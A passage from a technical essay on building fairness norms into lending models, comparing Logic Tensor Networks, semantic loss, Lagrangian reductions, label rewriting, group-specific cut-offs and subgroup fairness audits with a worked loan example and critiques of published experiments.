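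The other limitation is the amount of computation. Two outputs have four combinations, but the grid's 24 connections have nearly 17 million. Xu and colleagues avoid listing them by converting the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that gives the same sum. The calculation is fast if the circuit is small, but for some rules there is no known efficient way to build the circuit.

### Degrees of truth

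Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) defines the framework in full. A neural network learns some of the truth values, such as how true it is that an applicant is creditworthy. Arithmetic operations replace "and", "or" and "if … then". The table shows common choices for these operations, where $a = 0.9$ is the truth value of "refused" and $b = 0.2$ is the truth value of "reviewed".

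| Statement | Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Not refused | $1 - a$ | 0.10 |
| Refused and reviewed | $ab$ | 0.18 |
| Refused or reviewed | $a + b - ab$ | 0.92 |
| If refused, then reviewed (product form) | $1 - a + ab$ | 0.28 |
| If refused, then reviewed (Gödel form) | $1$ if $a \le b$, otherwise $b$ | 0.20 |

"For all applicants" becomes a kind of average. If the rule has truth values $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the individual applicants, the whole statement has the value

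$$1 - \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - u_i)^p \right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. As $p$ grows, the worst cases have more influence and the result approaches the lowest truth value in the list. The copying model refuses 380 of the 1,000 applicants, and if nobody reviews those refusals, the review norm has the value 0 for them and 1 for everyone else. The statement "every refusal is reviewed", which is false in classical logic, then has a truth value of 0.62 with $p=1$, 0.38 with $p=2$ and 0.18 with $p=5$.

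LTNs express the labels as axioms too. One axiom states that everyone whom the officers marked creditworthy is creditworthy, and another that nobody else is. A further average combines the axioms into an overall degree of satisfaction, and training minimises the shortfall from 1. With separate weights for labels and norms, the loss is

$$L = 1 - \big( \alpha \cdot \text{Sat}_{\text{labels}} + \beta \cdot \text{Sat}_{\text{norms}} \big), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

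Users can also weight axioms individually. In von Rueden and colleagues' general training problem, the shortfall of the norms is the penalty $L_k$ and its weight is $\lambda_k$. An LTN therefore adds a penalty to the loss as other soft constraints do, but its user writes the penalty as a sentence of logic.

Unlike the semantic loss, fuzzy logic can give different values to two wordings of the same rule. In product form, "refusal requires review" has the value 0.28 for the applicant above. Stating the rule twice, joined by "and", gives 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.08, although the meaning is the same. Xu and colleagues found a worse case when they tried to repeat their digit experiment with a fuzzy version of "exactly one digit". One wording had a truth value of 1 whatever the network predicted, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing from either.

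LTNs can express more than the semantic loss. The semantic loss handles rules about a fixed set of yes/no outputs, while an LTN can use rules about every applicant or every pair of applicants. Most of the fairness axioms in Kestel and Kern's list have this form.

### Testing a parity axiom

Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, used an LTN to enforce demographic parity. Two of the team work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They wanted users to be able to state a fairness requirement as one logical sentence, without rewriting the loss, and they chose this one:

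$$\forall x\,(\text{Priv}(x) \rightarrow C(x)) \ \leftrightarrow \ \forall x\,(\text{Unpriv}(x) \rightarrow C(x)).$$

$\text{Priv}(x)$ and $\text{Unpriv}(x)$ indicate which group $x$ belongs to, and $C(x)$ means that $x$ receives the favourable prediction. For the bank, the sentence means that everyone in group A gets a loan if and only if everyone in group B does.

In classical logic, this axiom does not require demographic parity. If the bank refuses at least one person in each group, both sides are false and therefore equivalent. A bank that approved 599 of 600 applicants in group A and 1 of 400 in group B would satisfy the axiom.

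Any link to parity therefore has to come from the fuzzy averaging. Suppose $p=1$ and $x$ ranges over all 1,000 applicants, as in the printed formula. For an applicant outside the group in question, the condition is false, so the implication has the value 1. With the copying model, group A has 420 approvals and 180 refusals, and the other 400 applicants each count as 1, so the left side is (400 + 420)/1,000 = 0.82. The right side is (600 + 200)/1,000 = 0.80. The two sides nearly match, although the approval rates are 20 points apart. If the bank raises group B's approval rate to 70%, the same as group A's, the right side becomes 0.88 and the gap between the two sides grows from 0.02 to 0.06.

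| Approval rates, A / B | Sides averaged over all applicants | Sides averaged within each group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 50% | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.50 |
| 70% / 55% | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.55 |
| 70% / 70% | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.70 |

The two sides are equal at 70% and 55% because the bank then refuses 180 people in each group. When the axiom is averaged over everyone, it requires equal *numbers* of refusals, which means equal rates only if the groups are the same size.

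Averaging each side over its own group fixes this, as the last column shows. LTNs can do this with what Badreddine and colleagues call *guarded quantifiers*, which restrict "for all" to cases that meet a condition, such as being under ten.

It is unclear whether Greco and colleagues averaged within groups. Their paper doesn't describe doing so, and $x$ in their equation ranges over all instances, but their results suggest that the program did something of the kind. One of their data sets, Adult, contains US census records used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. About two-thirds of the people are men, and 31% of the men and 11% of the women have high incomes. Averaged over everyone, the men's side of the axiom would be about 0.54 and the women's about 0.70. To bring the sides together, training would have to raise the predictions for men or lower those for women, which would widen the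 gap between the sexes. But the reported gap shrank from 20 percentage points to about 1. Anyone who implemented the printed formula literally could therefore end up enforcing a different norm.

$C(x)$ is a score, not a decision, so the axiom compares the groups' average scores. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves all of group A and half of group B.

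### Satisfying a rule by making its condition false

An if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false, which logicians call *vacuous* truth. A network can therefore make "refusal requires review" truer either by raising the review output or by lowering the refusal output. For the applicant with a refusal output of 0.9 and a review output of 0.2, lowering the refusal output to 0.1 and leaving the review output unchanged raises the truth value in product form from 0.28 to 0.92. The bank reviews no more files than before, and it lends to someone it would otherwise have refused. The semantic loss has the same problem, since the probability that the rule holds is also 0.92.

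The product form barely favours the intended route, raising the review output, over lowering the refusal output. At the starting point, a small rise in the review output increases the truth value by 0.9 times the size of the change, and an equally small fall in the refusal output increases it by 0.8 times. Under the Gödel form, the implication's value equals the conclusion's while the condition is truer than the conclusion, so slightly lowering the refusal output doesn't change it, and training can only raise the review output.

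Greco and colleagues chose the Gödel form for this reason, and found that it preserved accuracy better than the alternatives. Their explanation does not quite fit their axiom, because its conditions are facts about group membership, which the network cannot change. The usual fuzzy implications all return the conclusion's value when the condition is exactly 1, and return 1 when it is exactly 0. The difference in accuracy probably comes from the "if and only if" in the middle of the axiom, which LTNs normally build from two implications joined by "and".

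The choice of implication affects people in both groups. Suppose the two sides of the "if and only if" are average scores of 0.70 for group A and 0.50 for group B. With Gödel implications, the "if and only if" has the value of the lower side, so training raises scores in group B and doesn't change those in group A. With product implications, training also lowers scores in group A a little. Whether to achieve equality partly by treating the better-off group worse is a moral question, but here the answer depends on a technical setting that few people outside the project would think to ask about.

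In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) blame vacuous satisfaction for a collapse in accuracy. They trained networks to predict how a case will end from its first few steps, using records of hospital sepsis cases, traffic fines and loan applications at a Dutch bank. Their rules came from experts or from automatic analysis of the records. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the target cases and raises few false alarms.

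On the sepsis data, an LTN trained only on the labels had an F1 score of 69.1%. Adding the rules cut F1 to 18.8% and accuracy to 21%. The rules had pushed the network towards the wrong answer, since each prediction was yes or no and reversing them all would have given 79% accuracy. F1 fell less on the two loan application datasets, from 53.2% to 45.0% on one and from 69.7% to 66.3% on the other.

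Vacuous truth may not be the whole explanation. One of the paper's sample rules predicts complications if a patient over 60 waits more than two hours for antibiotics after surgery. The patient's age and waiting time are recorded facts, so the network cannot make the condition false. But it can make the rule true in another unhelpful way, by predicting complications for everybody.

The remedy has two stages. The network first trains for five rounds with 80% of the weight on the labels and 20% on the rules. Each rule $i$ then receives the score

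$$g_i = \bar{s}_i \cdot e^{-\lambda \, \text{Var}(s_i)},$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the rule's average truth value on a separate set of cases, $\text{Var}(s_i)$ is the variance of those values, and $\lambda$ is 1 or 2. The method discards rules that score below a threshold and trains for another 50 rounds on the rest. On the sepsis data this brought F1 to 75.8%, compared with 70.6% for an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, trained without rules.

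The gain looks much bigger on a second test set, to which De Santis and colleagues added many cases that obey the rules. Such cases made up 4% of the sepsis training data but 32% of this test set. The LSTM had an F1 score of 73.3%, the two-stage method 90.0%, and the LTN with unpruned rules 37.5%. Adding these cases gives an advantage to models that follow the rules, so the 5-point gain on the ordinary test is a better estimate of how much the rules helped with prediction.

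Pruning is reasonable for social knowledge, because a factual rule that the cases keep contradicting may well be wrong. It can be harmful for norms, because the bank particularly needs to state those that past decisions keep violating. After the first stage, the bank's network might behave much like the copying model, for which the review norm has an average truth value of 0.62 and a variance of 0.24. With $\lambda = 1$ the norm's score is 0.49, so a threshold of 0.5 would delete the norm because the model violates it.

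### Experiments with fairness axioms

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, were among the first to train an LTN on fairness axioms. They began by simulating loan customers whose credit risk depended on four hidden factors, such as stable income and restrained spending, but not on sex. They then distorted the recorded features to imitate under-reporting of errors for women. A network trained on these records treated the sexes differently.

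To correct this, they divided the women and the men into five bands each by true quality as a customer, and added one axiom per band:

$$\forall x \in F_i,\ y \in M_i:\ D(x) \leftrightarrow D(y).$$

$D(x)$ means that customer $x$ will default, and $F_i$ and $M_i$ are the women and men in band $i$. Because each variable ranges only over its own group, the axiom avoids the problem with group sizes. After further training, the gap between the sexes fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez call this quantity "disparity impact". It must be a difference, because a value near zero would indicate extreme unfairness under the ratio they define elsewhere in the paper.

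The result shows that the method can remove a known distortion when the true quality of every customer is available, which happens only in a simulation. For real data, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez sorted each group by the network's scores and split it into fifths. The axioms then pair the top fifth of one group with the top fifth of the other, however much the two differ in reality. This pushes the two groups towards the same spread of scores, which is close to demographic parity, rather than comparing similar people.

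The fuzzy "if and only if" also depends on more than how equal two scores are. With the paper's product forms, its truth value is only 0.56 when two people both score 0.5, but 0.75 when they score 0.9 and 0.8. Training can therefore satisfy the axiom better by making predictions more extreme, even if they become less equal.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tested the method on the Adult data, a German set of credit records and the COMPAS data on defendants. It met the fairness thresholds they had taken from earlier work, and its accuracy was on average 7.1% higher than that of another network with fairness constraints in its loss.

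Greco and colleagues used the same three data sets. The ratio in the table is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the other group's, so 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Data | Ratio in the recorded outcomes | Ratio with the axiom | Accuracy without the axiom | Accuracy with the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.362 | 0.949 | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| COMPAS | 0.805 | 0.957 | 63.1% | 64.3% |
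| German | 0.907 | 0.966 | 67.5% | 69.9% |

The final ratios are close to parity, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the axiom. The paper gives "baseline" ratios and rate differences for an LTN trained without it, and on all three data sets these match the recorded outcomes to three decimal places. A classifier that is wrong about 20% to 37% of the time is unlikely to reproduce the recorded rates so exactly, so the baseline figures probably describe the data and not a trained model. If so, we don't know how biased the network is without the axiom.

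Accuracy went up in every case, which is surprising because the constraint conflicts with the labels. Greco and colleagues suggest that the baseline was overfitting and that the axiom reduced this. The German result is weak evidence because 700 of the 1,000 applicants in that data set are recorded as good risks, so a model that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time and achieve perfect parity.

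The experiments on Adult also show how users control the strength of a norm. Greco and colleagues kept the weight of the labels fixed and increased the weight of the axiom. The groups reached near-equality when the axiom's weight was about 2.7. That number has no meaning outside the experiment, so a bank that wants approval rates to differ by at most 2 percentage points has to try weights until it finds one that works.

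None of this shows that logic is better than an ordinary penalty. Kestel and Kern compared the two on their data about public health insurance. They trained one network without any norm, then continued training it in two ways. Both versions discouraged the network from changing its prediction when the person's protected attribute was flipped. (Heilmann and colleagues had earlier given LTNs counterfactual axioms and constructed the counterfactuals more carefully.) One version used an LTN, in which "the two scores are equal" has the truth value $e^{-(a-b)^2}$ for scores $a$ and $b$ before and after the flip. The other added a second log loss that treats one of the scores as the label for the other.

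| Training | Accuracy | Gap in favourable rates | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 79.1% | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Logical loss | 79.2% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 0.091 | 0.047 |

The two versions performed almost identically, as expected from the formulas. When two scores differ by a small amount $d$, the truth value of the claim that they are equal falls below 1 by $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is approximately $d^2$. The logical loss is then also a penalty on squared differences, but it averages them in an unusual way. However, Kestel and Kern noticed that the ordinary penalty mostly moved the scores of the disadvantaged group, while the logical loss moved both groups' scores towards each other.

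They argue that the benefit of LTNs is convenience, because a user can add another requirement as a line of logic without working out a new penalty. This helps a team that wants to try several norms before choosing one. Greco and colleagues' axiom is short and easy to read, but it takes a calculation to discover that its literal version equalises the wrong quantity. A team that writes norms this way should therefore test each axiom on a few invented sets of decisions before training on it.

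### Whether LTNs guarantee a rule

An LTN adds a penalty to the loss. Training raises the degree to which the axioms hold, but that degree may stay well below 1 if the labels conflict with them. After training, the bank runs the network without the axioms. Kestel and Kern state that LTNs cannot guarantee that a constraint holds, and in their experiment about two-thirds of the original gap in favourable rates remained. Popoola and Sheppard's review of fairness and explanations is therefore wrong about LTNs, its main example, when it claims that neurosymbolic methods satisfy logical constraints "by design" and offer stronger guarantees than methods that add a penalty to the loss.

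A mistaken citation may explain the claim. Popoola and Sheppard credit LTNs to Wagner and d'Avila Garcez but cite a 2020 paper by Riegel and colleagues, which introduced a different design called *logical neural networks*. According to Kestel and Kern, the structure of these networks guarantees that their formulas hold.

A norm can also have a high degree of satisfaction overall while a few people suffer severe violations. With $p=1$, the review norm has a truth value of 0.95 whether 50 of the 1,000 applicants suffer a complete violation or every applicant's individual value is 0.95. With $p=5$, the truth value falls to 0.45 in the first case and stays at 0.95 in the second. A large $p therefore protects individuals better, but it makes training less stable because a few outliers dominate each step. Greco and colleagues got their best results with $p=1$.

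A better test is to count violations only on new cases to which the rule applies. *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring* (De Santis, Park and colleagues, 2026), a companion study on the same four sets of records, used this approach. It defined compliance as the share of applicable rules that a model's predictions obey, where a rule applies if its condition is true. LTNs with rules complied more than networks without rules, especially where the training data contained few compliant cases.

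That study also compared LTNs with the semantic loss. On sepsis data, with a test set that again had many rule-abiding cases, an LSTM had an F1 score of 71.6% without rules, 69.7% with the semantic loss and 91.2% as part of an LTN. But the LTN also received some of the rules as additional input features, so the comparison does not show that fuzzy logic is the better way to turn a rule into a loss.

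The bank could measure compliance in the same way. If the copying model refuses 380 of 1,000 applicants and nobody reviews the refusals, averaging over all applicants gives the review norm a truth value of 0.62, even though compliance is zero among the 380 people the norm is meant to protect. The 620 approvals satisfy the norm vacuously because it applies only to refusals.

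## Holding group rates within a stated limit

A bank can use a method that takes the limit as an input, such as a gap of at most 2 percentage points between approval rates. The method then works out the weights, labels or cut-offs that meet the limit, so the bank does not have to try penalty weights until one works.

### What a tolerance costs

Suppose the bank has a perfect ranking, in which everyone the officers marked creditworthy (420 of 600 people in group A and 200 of 400 in group B) scores above everyone in the same group whom they marked down. If the bank approves the same share $r$ of both groups, with $r$ between 0.5 and 0.7, it refuses $420 - 600r$ people in group A whom the officers favoured and approves $400r - 200$ people in group B whom they did not. The total number of errors, judged against the officers' marks, is

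$$(420 - 600r) + (400r - 200) = 220 - 200r.$$

The number of errors is smallest at $r = 0.7$, where the bank approves 80 extra people in group B. No model can achieve exact parity with fewer than 80 errors in 1,000, although these are really errors only if the officers were right.

A looser limit reduces the model's accuracy less. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", which requires the selection rate for every race, sex or ethnic group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule concerns employment, but the bank could adopt the same ratio.

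| Limit | Approval rates, A / B | Errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 50% | 0 |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 70% / 56% | 24 |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 70% / 60% | 40 |
| Gap of at most 2 points | 70% / 68% | 72 |
| Exact parity | 70% / 70% | 80 |

The tolerance is therefore part of the norm. Enforcing "Approval rates should not differ by group" can cause 80 errors or 24, depending on the tolerance, which that sentence does not include.

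The sentence also doesn't specify whether to raise one group's rate or lower the other's. In the table, the bank always raises group B's rate, because one percentage point is four people in group B and six in group A. If group A had 400 people and group B had 600, raising group B to 70% would cause 120 errors and lowering group A to 50% would cause 80. A program that minimises errors would then refuse 80 people whom the officers had marked creditworthy, without approving any more people in group B. A bank that objects to this has to add a second requirement, such as a minimum approval rate.

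### Letting training find the weight

The standard way to minimise one quantity while limiting another is to use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that changes during training. If $\tau$ is the tolerance, the problem is

$$\min_f \ \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \ \Big[ \text{errors}(f) + \lambda \, \big(\text{gap}(f) - \tau\big) \Big].$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first fits the model $f$ with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed. The second measures the gap and raises $\lambda$ if the gap exceeds the tolerance $\tau$, or lowers it, though never below zero, if the gap is smaller than $\tau$. The user therefore has to choose $\tau$ but not $\lambda$.

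Agarwal and colleagues showed how to do this with almost any existing learning program. For a fixed multiplier, the penalty adds a set amount to the objective for each approval in the group with the higher rate and subtracts a set amount for each approval in the other. These amounts change how much each applicant's classification matters, so the problem becomes ordinary classification with weighted examples. If we measure the gap in the loan example in percentage points and count errors in people, each approval subtracts $\lambda/4$ in group B and adds $\lambda/6$ in group A. The table shows the label and weight that the learning program receives for each kind of applicant.

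| Applicant | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, marked creditworthy | Approve, 1 | Approve, 0.67 | Approve, 0.17 |
| A, marked down | Refuse, 1 | Refuse, 1.33 | Refuse, 1.83 |
| B, marked creditworthy | Approve, 1 | Approve, 1.50 | Approve, 2.25 |
| B, marked down | Refuse, 1 | Refuse, 0.50 | Approve, 0.25 |

When $\lambda$ passes 4, the rebate in group B exceeds the loss from an error, and the label in the last row flips. The multiplier at that point means that tightening the tolerance by one percentage point adds four errors.

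The flip also explains why the method returns a *randomised* classifier. When the multiplier is just below 4, the copying model is best and the gap is 20 points. Just above 4, the best model approves everyone in group B, which puts that group 30 points ahead. Neither model meets a 2-point limit, but using the second one 36% of the time gives an average gap of $20 - 0.36 \times 50 = 2$ points and an average of 72 errors. Agarwal and colleagues keep the models from all rounds and pick one at random for each decision. With real data the change is usually more gradual, because applicants who look nearly creditworthy switch to approval at a smaller multiplier. Even so, an applicant's result may depend partly on chance, which a bank would have to explain to the people it refused.

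A bank that wants a single fixed model can try a range of multipliers and choose among the resulting models. This works well for two groups. With four groups, the search covers three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

The method covers demographic parity, equalised odds and many related definitions of fairness. It does not cover predictive parity, because the groups it compares must stay fixed while the model changes, and predictive parity compares the people the model approves, who change with the model. The method also requires data on each person's group membership during training, but not afterwards.

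### Rewriting the labels

Another approach leaves the loss unchanged and changes the labels until they satisfy the limit. The simplest version does this once, relabeling 80 people in group B as creditworthy, and then trains the model as usual. But the model may be unable to reproduce the new labels. If nothing in the data distinguishes the chosen 80 from the other 120 people whom the officers marked down, a simple model might approve only some of the 80, or approve others instead.

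Moving Targets, a method that Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2020) describe in *Teaching the Old Dog New Tricks*, repeats the relabelling and takes account of what the model managed to learn. After each round of training, an optimisation program looks for labels $z$ that satisfy the limit and minimise

$$L(z, y^*) + \frac{1}{\alpha} L(z, y),$$

where $y^*$ are the original labels, $y$ are the model's current predictions, $L$ measures disagreement and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the officers marked an applicant down. If the model already approves her, relabelling her as creditworthy adds one disagreement with the officers and removes one with the model, so it costs nothing overall. If the model refuses her, relabelling her adds two disagreements. The new labels therefore favour people whom the model is already inclined to approve. Once the predictions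 satisfy the limit, the program looks for labels closer to the original ones without moving far from the current predictions.

Because the optimisation program doesn't use the model's internals, it can handle limits on actual yes/no decisions, and any learning method can train the model. But nobody has proved that, in general, the process converges or meets the limit.

In a workshop version of the paper, Detassis and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, with race as the protected attribute. They measured disparity by adding up the differences between each group's outcome rates and the overall rates, and set the limit at 20% of the disparity in the training data. For the bank, the same limit would allow a gap of 4 points. Their results are averages over five runs, measured on the training data.

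| Method | Accuracy | Remaining disparity (limit 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no limit | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| Neural network, labels changed once | 86.5% | 0.08 |
| Neural network, Moving Targets | 84.1% | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression, Moving Targets | 80.5% | 0.20 |
| Random forest, Moving Targets | 76% | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 83.4% | 1.70 |

Moving Targets cut the disparity by almost four-fifths, but changing the labels just once did better on both measures. The random forest's result is less impressive than it looks, because about 76% of the people in the data have low incomes. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have about the same accuracy and no disparity.

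Repeating the relabelling helped more when the limit was harder to meet. In one task, a network had to predict wine quality while assigning about the same number of wines to each grade, although some grades were much more common than others. The spread in the grades' frequencies was 0.200 without the limit, 0.073 after a single relabelling and 0.018 with Moving Targets. Moving Targets was also more accurate than the single relabelling (50.6% against 48.0%).

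The penalty method failed. Increasing its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the disparity from 1.6 to 3.1 times the level in the data. The penalty compared the groups' average raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities and decisions, and Detassis and colleagues suspect that this approximation caused the problem. A bank that uses a smooth approximation of the gap in decisions should therefore also measure the actual gap.

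The later version of the paper adds a Lagrangian method to the comparison. On the Adult data, the method was 87% accurate but did not meet the limit. On data about crime rates in US communities, it met the limit and explained 58% of the variation, compared with 48% for a neural network with Moving Targets. The comparison may understate the Lagrangian method's performance, because the method is designed to produce a random mixture of models and Detassis and colleagues used only one.

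### Setting a cut-off for each group

The bank can also leave the trained model alone and change how it turns scores into decisions. With a perfect ranking, it approves the top 420 people in group A and the top 280 in group B. This requires a lower cut-off for group B, which may or may not be lawful for a lender. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose such cut-offs while keeping errors as low as possible.

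They also proposed a weaker form of equalised odds called *equal opportunity*, which requires only that the true positive rate be the same in every group. For the bank, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. One cut-off per group is enough, because the bank can raise a group's true positive rate to the target by lowering that group's cut-off.

Equalised odds also requires false positive rates to match across groups, and a single cut-off per group usually can't match both rates. Suppose the score is less informative about group B, where the chosen cut-off approves 80% of reliable applicants and 20% of unreliable ones. In group A, a strict cut-off approves 75% of reliable applicants and no unreliable ones, while a looser cut-off approves 90% and 20%, respectively. To match group B, the bank could use the strict cut-off in group A and give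 everyone below it a 20% chance of a loan. Group A's true positive rate would then be $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.80$ and its false positive rate 0.20, but the bank would have deliberately made its decisions about group A less accurate.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, from people in four racial groups, to calculate the cost of several rules. They assumed that a lender makes money on borrowers who have at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

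| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same cut-off for everyone, among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this difference. Equalised odds was expensive because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group with the least informative scores. Hardt and colleagues argue that this gives lenders a reason to collect better data on that group. The exact percentages matter less than their order, because the study counted a default on any account, which is much more common than a default on a particular new loan. The calculation also required exact equality, and allowing a tolerance would reduce the cost.

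Separate cut-offs require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. If it doesn't, it can train another model to estimate the group from the other features, as *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) does. Errors in those estimates affect which applicants benefit from the adjustment.

### Comparing the two stages

Agarwal and colleagues compared their training method with Hardt and colleagues' cut-offs on four data sets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations. Both methods removed most of the disparity, usually with little loss of accuracy. With the cut-offs, disparities on new data were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but there were sometimes more errors than with the training method at a similar level of disparity.

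Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that many such comparisons are unfair to cut-offs for two reasons. Researchers usually require exact equality from the cut-offs but allow the competing method some slack. They also often compare methods that start from different underlying models, so an apparent advantage may come from a better model rather than a better way of meeting the limit.

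To solve the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best cut-offs for any stated tolerance. To solve the second, they take a model trained with a fairness constraint and choose new cut-offs for each group that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness. They call this *unprocessing*. It shows how accurate the model's scores are without the constraint, so models trained with and without constraints can be compared on equal terms.

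They trained about 11,000 models across 11 test scenarios and six data sets, the largest with 2.3 million records. In the main experiments, the models predicted outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance from US census survey data, and the norm was equalised odds across four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning and fairness methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' reduction. They then took the model whose scores were most accurate after unprocessing, adjusted its cut-offs to a range of tolerances and compared the results with all 1,000 models on new data.

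The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every tolerance, within the margin of statistical error. It also took less time to produce. Agarwal and colleagues' method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on.

This agrees with a theorem of Hardt and colleagues. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's chance of a good outcome, then choosing the best cut-offs on those scores gives a classifier close to the best possible one that satisfies equalised odds. On tables of census data, standard methods probably produce scores that are close enough. Cruz and Hardt did not test demographic parity, nor did they test images or text, where scores may be further from the ideal.

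On three of the five census tasks in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the model with the most accurate scores came from a method that adjusts the data or the training for fairness. Cruz and Hardt think these methods helped by producing better scores, since the cut-offs could then be set to reach any level of fairness. The practical advice is to train the most accurate model available and adjust the cut-offs afterwards. A bank that can't use an applicant's group when it makes a decision can't follow this advice directly, so a training method like Agarwal and colleagues' is still clearly useful to it.

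Cruz and Hardt also refused to use the COMPAS and German credit data sets, which feature in much of the research on fairness, including the experiments with Logic Tensor Networks. They cite measurement bias and other serious problems in the COMPAS data. The German credit data has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973–1975 and encodes sex so that it cannot be recovered. Small differences between methods on these data sets are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

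### Unfairness within groups

The measured gap depends on which groups the bank compares. On Cruz and Hardt's income task, the most accurate model violated equalised odds by 0.38 with four racial groups but by only 0.16 with the two largest. Combining attributes can reveal gaps that no single attribute shows at all. Suppose half of each group in the loan example are women, and the bank approves these numbers of people:

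| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| Group B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Both | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

The bank approves 70% of each group and 70% of each sex, which is exact parity on both attributes, yet it refuses 60% of the women in group B and none of the men in that group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example. In a population divided equally by race and sex, a classifier that approves only Black men and white women approves 50% of each race and each sex, but no Black women.

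Their follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), found the same problem in four real data sets, where classifiers trained with limits only on single attributes remained substantially unfair to subgroups. This can happen without anyone intending it. A training program that has to equalise a few averages will do so in the way that loses the least accuracy, which may mean approving more people from one part of a group and fewer from another.

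Kearns and colleagues apply the limit, $\gamma$, to a very large collection of subgroups at once. They multiply each subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay below $\gamma$. In the loan example, women in group B make up 20% of applicants and their rate is 30 points below the overall rate, which gives $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. If $\gamma = 0.01$, the bank fails the test because 0.06 is above the limit.

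Multiplying by size is necessary because a rate calculated from a few people is unreliable, but it leaves small groups with little protection. If the bank refused all ten members of a small minority, the result would be $0.01 \times 0.7 = 0.007$ and the bank would pass. A norm that protects small minorities needs a separate check, probably one that examines individual cases.

The amount of data required is manageable. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 combinations, but the number of records needed to test all of them under this measure grows roughly with the number of attributes. Computation is the harder problem. Finding a subgroup that the bank treats differently is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the bank's decisions from protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can always find such a subgroup,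 even when limited to simple combinations such as "woman and in group B".

In practice, Kearns and colleagues use ordinary learning programs to search. An "auditor" program looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, and a "learner" program retrains the classifier with an added penalty for that subgroup. The two alternate many times, and the final classifier is a random mixture of the models from all rounds. This extends Agarwal and colleagues' method from a short list of groups to a collection too large to list. A theoretical version of the algorithm, which assumes a perfect search program, provably finds the best solution in polynomial time, meaning reasonably fast. Popoola and Sheppard report this guarantee for the algorithm, but the version that Kearns and colleagues ran is guaranteed only to reach the solution eventually.

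The test used records of 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. A subgroup was any set of communities that could be defined by a weighted sum of 18 attributes, mostly about race. The limit applied to false positive rates. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong about 30% of the time. The classifiers ranged from an error of about 12% with a subgroup violation of 0.025 to about 21% with no violation. Most runs needed 6,000 rounds or more to settle.

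Eliminating the violations therefore added about 9 percentage points of error, but the options in between added less. The follow-up study found large gains in fairness for mild losses of accuracy. The auditor's search is imperfect and can miss violations, so a bank that passes such an audit has better evidence of fairness than one that checked race and sex separately, but not proof.

### Whether the limit holds for new applicants

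A model that meets a limit on past applicants may miss it on the next ones by chance alone. Suppose the bank's true approval rate is exactly 70% in both groups. Among the next 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, the observed gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{600} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.030,$$

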